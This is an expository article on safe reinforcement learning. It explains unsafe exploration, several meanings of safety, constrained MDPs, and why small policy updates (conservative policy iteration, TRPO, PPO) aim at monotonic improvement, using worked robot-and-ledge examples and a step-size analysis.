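# Safe reinforcement learning by restricting policy updates and exploration

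## Unsafe exploration and how surveys classify the remedies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over time it comes to favour actions that have brought more reward. Researchers have used the method for playing board games, controlling robots, cooling data centres and fine-tuning language models. Outside a simulator, a failed trial can break a machine or injure someone.

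The subfield of safe reinforcement learning deals with this problem. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) define it as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters during learning, deployment or both. One classical remedy starts from already acceptable behaviour and changes it only a little in each round of learning. Related remedies limit where the agent may explore or which actions it may take.

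### States, actions and policies

Suppose a legged robot is learning to cross a platform with a ledge along one side. At each time step, the robot is in some *state*, which includes its position, speed and joint angles. It chooses an *action*, here a set of motor commands, then enters a new state and receives a *reward*, such as a point for every ten centimetres of progress. A Markov decision process describes this set-up formally using the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

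The robot chooses actions using a *policy*, π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, with a reward t steps from now multiplied by γᵗ. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, and the robot looks roughly 1/(1−γ) = 100 steps ahead. J(π) is the expected return under policy π, and the goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy that maximizes it.

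The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return the robot can expect from that state if it follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. The *advantage* of the action is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Suppose that one metre from the ledge, the robot steps away from the edge nine times in ten and towards it one time in ten. The expected return is 22 after a step away and 2 after a step towards the edge. The value of the state is then 0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 2 = 20, so the step away has an advantage of +2 and the step towards the edge has an advantage of −18. The advantages in a state always sum to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities. Many learning algorithms work by making actions with positive advantage more likely.

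How far has such an update moved the policy? Two measures are in common use. Suppose the update raises the probability of stepping away from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowers the other from 0.10 to 0.05. The *total variation* distance is half the sum of the absolute changes, ½(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) of the new distribution p from the old distribution q is the sum of p ln(p/q) over the actions:

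0.95 ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.017.

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal. Unlike total variation, it is not symmetric, and exchanging old and new in the same example gives about 0.021. It also depends on which probabilities change. Raising one action's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 and raising another's from 0.001 to 0.011 both give a total variation of 0.01, but the KL divergence of the second change is about eighty times that of the first, because an action the robot almost never took has become eleven times as likely. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence, so an algorithm that limits the KL divergence also limits the total variation. Since a policy has a separate distribution over actions in every state, most algorithms limit the average divergence over the states the current policy visits.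 The policies within an average divergence δ of the current one form its *trust region*, and trust-region methods choose the next policy from inside it.

### Why exploration is dangerous

An agent can learn what an action is worth only by trying it or a similar one. A robot that always repeated its best gait so far might never discover a better one, so learning algorithms add exploration. In the simplest scheme, ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. Other schemes choose each action with a probability proportional to how promising it looks, or add random noise to the motor commands.

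None of these schemes accounts for danger. Suppose the robot has already found the fastest path, which runs beside the ledge for 100 steps, and that at each step one of its four possible moves would take it over the edge. With ε = 0.05, the chance of a fatal random move is 0.05 × ¼ = 0.0125 per step, and the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 1 − 0.9875¹⁰⁰, or about 72 per cent. The robot therefore falls on most crossings, even though it has learned the correct path. García and Fernández give the example of a model helicopter learning to hover, where ε-greedy exploration can mean constant crashes. More systematic exploration can be worse. The R-max algorithm assigns the highest possible value to states the agent has not yet visited, so the agent heads for the places it knows least about.

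Some of these errors are permanent. Much of the theory of exploration assumes ergodicity, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A helicopter that crashes and cannot take off again violates this assumption. García and Fernández conclude that in a high-risk environment, an agent without outside knowledge cannot avoid undesirable states altogether, because it has to visit such a state before it can label it as undesirable. The outside knowledge may be a set of demonstrations, a teacher who steps in, a model of the dynamics or a policy that already works. They add that a good starting point is not enough, because once the agent explores beyond it, it reaches states that the initial knowledge does not cover, and the risk of damage rises again. The learning that follows therefore also needs some form of control.

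Exploration can be unsafe even when the damage is not catastrophic. In *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues (2016) worked with a real search-and-rescue rover that had to learn how to position its flippers. Learning took many physical trials, some of which could endanger the robot or wear it out quickly. To address this, they added a bound on the probability of unwanted trials to an existing algorithm, Contextual Relative Entropy Policy Search ("relative entropy" is another name for KL divergence).

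### Three meanings of safety

The word "safe" covers several different requirements. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect five definitions, from a dictionary's to the demand that the agent be able to get back from wherever it goes, so that its errors are reversible. For judging methods that restrict updates, three meanings matter most, and a small example separates them. Let the platform offer two routes. The short one, beside the ledge, earns a return of 10, and the robot falls on 3 crossings in 100. The long one earns 6, and the robot never falls. (Discounting is left aside here.)

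**Danger encoded in the reward.** The designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each fall and leave the rest of the problem unchanged. With a penalty of 100, the short route is worth 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 7, still more than the long route's 6, so the best policy always takes it and falls on 3 crossings in 100. With a penalty of 200, the short route is worth only 4, so the best policy always takes the long route. The switch comes at a penalty of about 133, which the designer could compute only by knowing the risks beforehand. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that, in general, a weighted sum of reward and cost needs tuning and does not guarantee that any particular safety limit holds.

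**An expected cost under a limit.** A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the two apart. Besides the reward it has a cost signal c(s,a), and the expected discounted sum of the costs, J_C(π), must stay at or below a limit d:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

There may be several costs, each with its own limit. A policy that respects all the limits is *feasible*. In the example, let a fall cost 1 and let d = 0.01. The best feasible policy takes the short route on one crossing in three. Its expected return is about 7.3, and it falls on average once per 100 crossings, which is exactly the limit. No deterministic choice of route does as well. This illustrates a result from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on these processes, that the optimal policy need not depend on the past but may have to randomise. The *Lagrange multiplier* is the penalty per unit of cost at which the two routes are equally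 good, which here is again 133. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a large class of algorithms that learn this multiplier during training, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it while the agent is below the limit.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that a limit on expected cost treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. A cost of 100 on one run in a hundred has the same average as a cost of 1 on every run. The paper proposes measuring the expected maximum number of consecutive steps with a cost, which captures how long the agent stays in unsafe conditions without a break. Discounting also makes a policy that delays its falls look safer than one that falls early. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 200 adds only about 0.13 to the sum.

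A *state-wise constraint* requires the cost of every transition to stay below its threshold, on every path the policy can produce (Zhao, He and colleagues, *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). The paper gives the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Releasing glasses correctly on average is not enough. In the platform example, this constraint rules out the short route, and with it the mixture that was optimal earlier, leaving only the long route.

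One intermediate position is to limit the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that this problem is hard to solve directly and that researchers often limit the expected number of visits to unsafe states instead. This substitute is conservative, because the probability of at least one visit is never larger than the expected number of visits. A requirement can also apply at every step but only on average, in which case individual violations are still possible.

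### Safe while learning, or safe once trained

Each of these requirements can apply to the finished policy alone or to every policy the agent uses during training. Zhao and colleagues write these policies as π₁, π₂, …, πₙ. Safety *after convergence* requires only that πₙ be feasible, while safety *during training* requires every policy in the sequence to be feasible.

Whether an agent must be safe during training or only afterwards determines what evidence a method can use. García and Fernández discuss a risk-sensitive algorithm by Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki that learns the probability of ending in an error state, such as a helicopter crash or a bankruptcy, and weighs it against the return. The algorithm estimates this probability from experience, so the agent has to reach error states repeatedly before it can avoid them. This is sensible in a simulator but not on a real helicopter,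 however good the final policy is. García and Fernández observe that most methods of this type are designed to produce a safe final policy and do little to make exploration safe.

Safety during training requires more prior knowledge and more conservative exploration. Zhao and colleagues describe two ways to achieve it under state-wise constraints. In the first, the designer specifies a set of policies known to be safe and projects the agent's policy back whenever it leaves the set. This requires extensive prior knowledge of the environment. In the second, the agent starts from a safe policy and expands the permitted set only after gathering enough information to confirm that the larger set is also safe. This requires less prior knowledge but makes exploration even more conservative. Kushwaha and colleagues also list an initial safe policy among the additional assumptions typically needed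 to guarantee safety during learning.

### Where the surveys put update limits

García and Fernández divide the field into two branches. Methods in the first change the objective, so that the agent maximises its worst-case return, trades return against risk, or maximises return under constraints. Methods in the second keep the objective and change exploration, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk. The division has lasted, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), which covers two tools control engineers use to certify that a system stays within safe bounds, still uses it to describe the earliest survey of the field.

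Later surveys classify the methods differently. Where they place Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, shows most clearly how they classify limits on policy updates. In each round, CPO chooses a new policy that is close to the current one and that it predicts will stay within the cost limit.

| Survey | What it sorts by | Place of update limits |
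|---|---|---|
| García and Fernández | Changed objective or changed exploration | No row of their own |
| Gu and colleagues | Five questions about policies, data, applications, benchmarks and open challenges | A separate group: trust-region methods with safety constraints |
| Zhao and colleagues | Safety after convergence or during training | One component of a method called Conservative Safety Critics |
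| Wachi and colleagues | Seven ways to formulate the constraint | CPO, under expected cumulative cost |
| Kushwaha and colleagues | Families of technique, single-agent and multi-agent | CPO, under "Lagrangian-based Policy Optimization" |

García and Fernández's 2015 table has no row for update limits, but their survey describes the aim and the means of cautious updating in separate branches. The aim appears under changed objectives, as a constraint that expected return must not fall below a set margin. García and Fernández recommend this constraint for improving a reasonably good policy through exploration, but it does not specify how large a change can be. The means appear under methods that use outside knowledge, in an evolutionary algorithm by José Antonio Martín H. and Javier de Lope that won the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement-learning competition. The algorithm started from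 several teachers' policies and allowed only slight changes to them, without a stated minimum return. A method that keeps its updates small *in order to* keep the return from falling belongs to both branches, so a table sorted by objective or exploration has no obvious place for it.

Much the same is true of the later schemes. A limit on updates is part of the learning procedure and can be combined with almost any objective and any kind of constraint. Wachi and colleagues sort methods by formulation, which puts CPO next to algorithms that share its cost limit but work quite differently. Conservative Safety Critics, which Zhao and colleagues file under safety after convergence, combines a trust region with a learned critic that estimates the danger of each proposed action. The agent draws again from its policy until the critic's estimate is low enough. The heading that Kushwaha and colleagues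 chose fits CPO only loosely, because CPO solves a small constrained problem at every update, whereas the basic Lagrangian methods adjust a penalty over many updates. Only Gu and colleagues include the restriction on updates in the name of their group.

The surveys also differ on what CPO achieves. Kushwaha and colleagues call it a landmark that keeps policies safe throughout training, and the first general-purpose algorithm with such guarantees. Wachi and colleagues put a dash under CPO's safety guarantee in their table. Kushwaha and colleagues state the formal result, which is that each new policy meets the cost limit up to a bounded error. Whether this counts as a guarantee depends on how large the error can get, and the dash is the better summary for a reader who needs the limit to hold exactly. Even if it does count, the result concerns an expected cost, so it does not cover the state-wise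 requirement.

### The argument for small updates

The argument for restricting updates is structured like a mathematical induction. Let π₀ be the initial policy and J_min the lowest acceptable expected return.

1. The first policy is acceptable: J(π₀) ≥ J_min.
2. No update makes the policy worse: J(πₖ₊₁) ≥ J(πₖ) for every k.
3. Therefore every policy in the sequence is acceptable: J(πₖ) ≥ J_min for every k.

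The second line is the requirement of *monotonic improvement*. A version for constrained problems replaces return with cost, so that the first policy satisfies J_C ≤ d and every update preserves that property. In both versions, the size of the update matters because the agent has to judge a new policy before using it, from data that the old policy gathered. If the two policies act alike, they will mostly visit the same states, and the old data remain a fair guide to the new policy. After a large change, the robot may reach parts of the platform where it has hardly any data.

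The third line follows from the first two, so the argument depends on its premises, including several that the three lines leave unstated. Someone must have a baseline policy that is acceptable and must know that it is. On a robot this may be an engineer's hand-written controller, but a new task may have none. Expected return, or expected cost, must capture what makes a policy acceptable, so the argument covers only the first two meanings of safety, not the third. The second line must hold for the true expected return, although the agent sees only estimates from a limited number of trials. If a method offers a statistical guarantee, it has a failure probability ω, and the induction needs the guarantee to hold at every update in the sequence. The environment must also stay the same from one update to the next, because otherwise a comparison based on earlier data is a poor guide to how the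 current policy will perform. Finally, during training the robot must follow the policies in the sequence without added random exploration.

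## Small updates that never make the policy worse

The most direct way to improve a policy is *policy iteration*. The agent estimates Q(s,a) for its current policy, then switches in every state at once to the action with the highest estimate, which gives the *greedy* policy. With exact estimates, this switch never lowers the expected return. A learning agent has only approximate estimates, so monotonic improvement is not guaranteed.

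### Policy oscillation

Suppose the robot has so far kept to the middle of the platform, so it has hardly any data from beside the ledge, and its neural network overestimates the value of going there. A greedy update sends the robot along the ledge on every crossing, and its return falls sharply. The new data correct the estimates for the ledge, so the next update sends the robot back to the middle. By then most of the recent data come from the ledge, the estimates for the middle have drifted, and the cycle can start again.

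This problem is called *policy oscillation*. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019) points out that intermediate policies can fall below a safety threshold however good the final one is. According to *Safe Policy Iteration* (Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues, 2013), an error in either step of the procedure, estimating values or choosing the greedy action, is enough to cause oscillation.

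A single greedy update can make a policy much worse. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) starts from the standard result that if no state's estimated value is off by more than e, the greedy policy is worse than the old one by at most 2γe/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 198 times e, so an error of 0.1 could lower a state's value by almost 20, the entire value of the state one metre from the ledge in the earlier example.

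### The performance-difference identity

A short calculation gives the exact effect of any update. The advantage of an action is the average of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state and V is the value under the old policy, π. Let the robot follow a new policy, π′, and add up these terms along its path, with the usual discounting:

[r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁)] + γ²[r₂ + γV(s₃) − V(s₂)] + …

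The term γV(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γV(s₁) from the second, and the same happens all the way along. What remains is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … − V(s₀), which is the return of the new policy on this path minus the old policy's value at the start. The average over all paths is J(π′) − J(π), so

J(π′) = J(π) + E_π′[ Σₜ γᵗ A_π(sₜ,aₜ) ].

This is the *performance-difference identity*. To find out how much better the new policy is, one follows the new policy and adds up the advantages that its actions have under the old one. Grouping the terms by state gives an equivalent form,

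J(π′) = J(π) + Σₛ ρ_π′(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A_π(s,a),

where ρ_π′(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the new policy, with later visits discounted. These numbers add up to 1/(1−γ).

If the new policy's expected advantage is zero or more in every state, no term in the sum is negative and the return cannot fall. This is why policy iteration works with exact values. Once there are errors, some states will usually have negative terms, and the damage depends on how often the new policy visits them. The robot cannot measure that beforehand. From the old policy's data it can only estimate the same sum with the old visit counts:

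L(π′) = J(π) + Σₛ ρ_π(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A_π(s,a).

The *surrogate* objective, which stands in for the true return, is accurate for very small policy changes but can be badly wrong for large ones.

Reducing the platform to two states, the middle and the edge, with γ = 0.9, shows how wrong. The robot starts in the middle, where its old policy stays and earns 1 per step. From the edge, the old policy would step back, also earning 1, so both states are worth 10. Moving from the middle to the edge earns 2, which gives it an advantage of 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = +1. Walking along the edge earns −1 on average, because the robot sometimes slips, and has an advantage of −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −2. The robot has never been at the edge and wrongly estimates that walking along it is better than stepping back. The candidate policy therefore moves to the edge and stays there.

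The old policy visits only the middle, where the candidate's advantage is +1, so the surrogate predicts a gain of 10 × 1 = 10. When the robot follows the candidate, its advantage is +1 at the first step and −2 at each of the nine later steps, for a total change of 1 − 18 = −17. The surrogate therefore predicts a return of 20, but the true return is −7.

The guarantees that follow all correct for this error by subtracting a penalty from the gain predicted from the old data. The penalty grows with the difference between the old and new policies. If the predicted gain exceeds the penalty, the update improves the policy.

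### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford proposed moving only part of the way to the candidate. In their *conservative policy iteration*, the new policy is a mixture,

π_new(a|s) = (1−α) π(a|s) + α π′(a|s),

so that at each step the robot follows the candidate with probability α and the old policy otherwise. With α = 1 this is the greedy update again.

In the two-state example, the robot is at the edge on any step after the first with probability α, because only the candidate's actions take it there or keep it there. The change in return is 10α − 27α². The first term is the gain the surrogate predicts, and the second is the surrogate's error. The error is proportional to α² because it arises only when the robot follows the candidate instead of the old policy twice, once to reach the edge and again while it is there. When α is small, this is rare, and the predicted gain outweighs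 the error.

Kakade and Langford proved that something similar holds in general. Let G be the candidate's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and let m be the largest absolute value of its expected advantage in any single state. Then, for every α from 0 to 1,

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ α/(1−γ) × [ G − 2αγm / (1−γ(1−α)) ].

Here G = 1 and m = 2. The table below compares the surrogate's prediction, the true change in return and the change the theorem guarantees.

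| Mixing weight α | Predicted change | True change | Guaranteed change (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017 | +0.17 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 0.185 | +1.85 | +0.93 | −2.8 |
| 0.37 | +3.7 | about 0 | −7.7 |
| 1 | +10 | −17 | −26 |

To be certain of improving the policy, the agent sets α to about 0.017, the value that maximises the guaranteed change. This update improves the policy by twice the guaranteed amount. The best α would have been 0.185, about eleven times as large, with nearly six times the gain, but the agent could not have found it without already knowing what happens at the edge. Kakade and Langford also give a simpler rule that uses only G and the range of the rewards, which is 3 here. It would set α to 1/1,200. Safe steps are this small because the bound has to cover the worst environment consistent with G and m, and most environments are much more benign.

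The theorem has two further conditions that matter on a real robot. The first is that G must be known or estimated well. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) notes that conservative policy iteration might fail to improve the policy if the evaluation errors are very large. The second is a *restart distribution*, which lets the agent begin its trials in states the designer chooses, ideally spread widely over the problem. Kakade and Langford assume one because an agent that always starts from the same place may almost never see the states it has to learn about. They concede that this is a much stronger assumption than experience without resets. The improvement is then in the average return from the restart states, and a policy that does well on that average may still do poorly from the state in which the robot really starts.

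### Tighter bounds and larger problems

The bound above treats the candidate as if it differed from the old policy in every state. At each iteration, *safe policy iteration*, developed by Pirotta and colleagues, looks for the policy with the highest lower bound on improvement, and it stops when it finds none with a positive bound. They tested two versions on Blackjack and on chain-walk problems, in which an agent moves left or right along a row of states. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021), the longer journal version, gives a bound whose penalty depends on how much the two policies differ, averaged over the states the old policy reaches, and on the spread between the highest and lowest expected advantage. If the candidate differs from the old policy only in a few rarely visited states, the penalty is small and the agent can take a larger step.

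In the two-state example, the policies disagree in both states, so measuring their difference does not reduce the penalty. The advantages range from −2 to +1, a spread of 3, where Kakade and Langford's bound uses 2m = 4. This makes the penalty a quarter smaller for small α, but it is still ten times the true error of 27α².

All these guarantees need accurate values for essentially every state and action. That is realistic only in *tabular* problems, which are small enough for the agent to store a separate value for each state-action pair. In larger problems, the agent has to approximate the values with a neural network or another function that has fewer adjustable parameters than there are pairs, so correcting one estimate disturbs others. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing how the agent evaluates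 its policy.

*Reliable policy iteration* (RPI) looks for an estimate f(s,a) that meets two conditions for every state and action, rather than for the most accurate estimate. The estimate must be no lower than the previous one, and no higher than the reward plus the discounted value of f at the next step under the current policy. An estimate that meets the second condition cannot exceed the policy's true value, because repeating the one-step calculation can only raise the estimate and converges to the true value. RPI picks the qualifying estimate farthest from the previous one. A conservative variant, CRPI, adds a mixing step like Kakade and Langford's and sets α using a bound that includes the approximation error.

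The lower bound on the return therefore rises from one iteration to the next. The return itself may fall, but never below that bound. This is weaker than monotonic improvement, but it is enough for the inductive argument for small updates, because if the first policy's lower bound is already above J_min, no later policy's return drops below J_min. The designer has to supply a first estimate that satisfies the second condition, and the theory assumes that the agent can check both conditions exactly, which requires a model of the environment. The method may also stop making progress when the chosen class of functions contains no better estimate that meets the conditions. Eshwar and colleagues regard this as a consequence of reliability, not a defect.

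In an inventory-control test with 50 states and 50 actions, RPI had the best average final performance over 100 runs. Conservative policy iteration often had more accurate value estimates but ended with worse policies. The version for simulated robots replaced the exact conditions with a penalty during neural network training. Over five runs per task, its estimates mostly stayed below the measured returns, with some small violations early in training. The theorem's guarantee does not cover this penalty, so these robot results are evidence only about typical behaviour.

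### Trust region policy optimization

Mixing also has a practical drawback. A mixture of two neural networks is not in general a network of the same form, so the agent would have to store every candidate it had ever mixed in. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any pair of policies. Let α now stand for the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state, and A_max for the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Then

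J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − [4γA_max/(1−γ)²] α².

The proof pairs the two policies so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1−α in every state. The surrogate is correct through the first step where they disagree, so its error again comes from runs where they disagree at least twice, and is of order α². Since the square of the total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence, the penalty can also take the form C × KL_max, where C = 4γA_max/(1−γ)² and KL_max is the largest KL divergence in any state.

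An algorithm that maximises L(π_new) − C × KL_max at every update never lowers the policy's true return. When the new policy equals the old one, the penalty is zero and the expression equals J(π), so its maximum is at least J(π). The true return of the new policy is at least that maximum. This argument assumes exact advantages.

Schulman and colleagues do not run this algorithm, because its steps would be far too small. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 × A_max. If the KL divergence is at most K in every state, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √(K/2), and the expected advantage in any state is at most twice that distance times A_max. The discounted visits sum to 100, so the predicted gain is at most about 141 × A_max × √K. By this rough calculation, the gain can exceed the penalty only if K is below about 0.000013. In their experiments, Schulman and colleagues used the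 same discount factor and allowed an average divergence of 0.01, nearly 800 times as much. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee, for any task, that a step using the whole of that allowance won't make the policy worse.

The practical algorithm, TRPO, departs from the theory in several places. It maximises the surrogate subject to a limit δ on the divergence, instead of subtracting a penalty. Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose a penalty coefficient that worked reliably, but could use δ = 0.01 for all their tasks. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a survey, describes this change as absorbing the unknown constant C into the learning rate. The designer then chooses δ without using the theorem.

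The limit also applies to the average KL divergence over the states that the old policy visits, because an agent cannot check the maximum over every state in a large problem. An average can hide a drastic change in a rare state. If the robot spends one step in a thousand near the ledge, a KL divergence of 5 there adds only 0.005 to the average, half the allowance. In the two-state example, the old policy never visits the edge, so the average does not limit what the new policy does there. Schulman and colleagues compared the average with the maximum on the only task where they could compute the maximum, balancing a pole on a cart with a six-parameter policy. The version with the maximum learned somewhat more slowly and otherwise behaved similarly. This is weak evidence for policies with thousands of parameters, but using the average has become standard, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy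 Optimization* (2026) still does so.

The surrogate and the divergence are estimated from a finite number of trials. The simplest scheme, *single path*, runs the old policy and records the discounted rewards that follow each action. It then estimates how the new policy would do by weighting each recorded action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. A second scheme, *vine*, returns to selected states and tries several actions from each. Its estimates are much less noisy, but it requires a system that can return to an arbitrary state, which is possible in a simulator but usually not on a physical robot. The proof does not account for estimation error, though Schulman and colleagues say that Kakade and Langford's treatment of it would carry over.

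Even with these changes, the constrained problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network. TRPO approximates the surrogate by a linear function and the KL divergence by a quadratic function of the change in the network's parameters, ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, where the matrix F measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each combination of parameters. The best direction is s = F⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the surrogate. TRPO computes s approximately, without forming F, and moves as far in that direction as the KL limit δ allows under the quadratic approximation, which gives the update Δθ = √(2δ/sᵀFs) s.

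Both approximations can fail over that distance, so TRPO finishes with a *line search*, which starts with the full step and shrinks it until the surrogate improves and the measured average divergence is within δ. Schulman and colleagues report that without this check the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy. The check catches errors in the linear and quadratic approximations, but because it uses the old policy's data, it cannot catch an error in the surrogate itself, such as the one at the edge of the platform.

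### Proximal policy optimization

TRPO is slow and awkward to apply to large networks because of its constrained problem, as *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) notes. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) sought a method that would behave similarly but need only ordinary gradient steps. Their algorithm, PPO, has become one of the most popular of its kind, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), and developers also use it to train language models.

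Let r be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, so that r = 1 before the update. The surrogate is the average of r × A over the recorded actions. PPO replaces each term by

min( r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A ),

where clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) is r itself between 0.8 and 1.2 and the nearer limit outside that interval. The width of 0.2 is a setting. Suppose an action has an advantage of +2. Raising r from 1 to 1.2 raises its term from 2 to 2.4, but beyond 1.2 the term stays at 2.4 and there is nothing more to gain. For an action with an advantage of −18, the term stops improving once r falls below 0.8. If r has moved the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term. With r = 1.5 and an advantage of −18 the term is −27, and its gradient pushes the probability back down.

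PPO collects a batch of data with the old policy, then takes many gradient steps over several passes through the batch. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and 0.74 with the best version of a KL penalty. With neither, it was −0.39, because on one task the policy ended up much worse than random.

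Clipping thus prevents the worst failures in these tests, but it does not bound how far the policy moves. A clipped term is flat, so it contributes no gradient and cannot pull the ratio back when other terms change the network's parameters, which all the states share. Suppose the robot's ratio for stepping away from the ledge has reached the limit of 1.2 in one state but is still 1 in a similar state. The second state's term still pushes its ratio up, and because the network's outputs for similar states tend to change together, the first ratio may rise to 1.5.

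Ratios can overshoot the clipping interval on the very first step of an update. Every ratio starts at 1, where no term is clipped, so the gradient equals that of the unclipped surrogate. If the learning rate is too high, this step can carry many ratios far outside the interval, and those that moved in the direction that increases the surrogate then have no gradient to bring them back. Clipping also applies only to recorded actions in recorded states. It places no direct limit on changes to the probability of an action that the old policy almost never took and that is missing from the batch, or on changes to the policy in states that the old policy did not reach.

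Schulman and colleagues call the clipped objective a pessimistic bound, but it is a lower bound only on the unclipped surrogate. That surrogate still weights states by how often the old policy visits them, and it can be far above the true return, as in the two-state example. A policy that improves the clipped objective may therefore have a lower return than the previous policy.

### Whether these methods count as safe

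Papini and colleagues define safety as monotonic improvement, assuming that the reward already reflects any damage. They write that TRPO "cannot be considered safe" by this standard, and that PPO is even further from its theoretical origins. They accept the theorem behind TRPO and call the algorithm very efficient. But they object that the theorem needs a KL divergence that is impractical to compute for most kinds of policy, and that the approximations that make the algorithm usable remove its guarantee.

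Later work recovers some of the guarantee. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived a lower bound on the change in return that needs only the average KL divergence, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced CPO, uses it to argue that the trust region is a principled choice. If the agent solves TRPO's constrained problem exactly, an update can still lower the return, but by at most √(2δ) × γm/(1−γ)², where m is now the new policy's largest expected advantage, in absolute value, in any state. This bound is usually very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it comes to 1,400 × m. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when m is below about 0.07.

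The better defence of TRPO is empirical. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" reports that the method tends to improve monotonically with little tuning, and "Constrained Policy Optimization" likewise says that trust-region steps usually give monotonic improvement. In Schulman and colleagues' simulations, TRPO learned to make a swimmer, a hopper and a two-legged walker move forward. The same method with a fixed penalty instead of a fixed radius never got the hopper or the walker to make progress, even with the best step size from a search. This is good evidence that limiting the divergence makes learning more stable, but weaker evidence about individual updates, because the published curves are averages over five runs, and an average can rise while one of the runs falls.

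The two positions are compatible, since one concerns the worst case and the other the typical case. Which one matters depends on how much harm a bad update does. The locomotion experiments used 200 updates each. If each update independently had a 1 per cent chance of lowering the return, the chance of at least one decline would be about 87 per cent. In a simulator, a decline wastes some computing time, and later updates can repair it. A robot that starts well above J_min can also absorb many small declines. A robot that starts close to J_min, or one that a single bad policy would send over the ledge, needs a guarantee. Papini and colleagues obtain one for simpler gradient updates by calculating the step size and the number of trials per update, and they acknowledge that the amount of data this requires remains a concern.

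## Why the best step size is hard to choose

A robot's policy usually has adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, which together form a vector θ. A *policy gradient* method estimates the gradient g of the expected return, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the return fastest, and moves the parameters along it:

θ_new = θ + αg.

Here α is the learning rate. If it is too large, a single update can ruin the policy. If it is too small, the agent needs many more updates, each with its own batch of trials, and runs those trials with a policy that is worse than it could be.

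### How narrow the margin can be

A task with a single parameter illustrates the problem. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Adaptive Batch Size for Safe Policy Gradients* (2017), tested their methods on a controller that has to hold a position s near zero. At each step the controller draws a push a from a normal distribution with mean θs and standard deviation σ, and the position becomes s + a. The reward is −½(s² + a²), so it falls as the position gets further from zero and as the push gets stronger. With θ = 0 the controller pushes at random, and with θ = −1 the average push cancels the whole error in one step.

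Let σ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and let the starting positions be spread evenly between −2 and 2. Without the limits that the paper places on s and a, the expected return has an exact formula:

J(θ) = −5 − 10.33 × P(θ), with P(θ) = ½(1 + θ²) / (1 − 0.9(1 + θ)²).

The best parameter is about −0.59, with a return of −13.2, and both match the paper's values. A controller that starts at θ = 0 has a return of −56.7 and a gradient of −930. The next table gives the result of one update from θ = 0.

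| Learning rate α | New θ | New return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | −0.001 | −55.8 |
| 0.0001 | −0.09 | −25.1 |
| 0.00063 | −0.59 | −13.2 |
| 0.002 | −1.86 | −73.9 |
| 0.003 | −2.79 | minus infinity |

The best α is 0.00063, and one about three times as large makes the controller perform worse than it did before learning. In the last row, each push overshoots zero by more than the error it was correcting, so the position swings wider each time and the losses grow faster than discounting shrinks them.

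The best α also changes as the policy improves. At θ = −0.5 the gradient is only about −3, and the best α is 0.029, about 46 times as large as at the start. An agent that used this value at θ = 0 would move to θ = −27.

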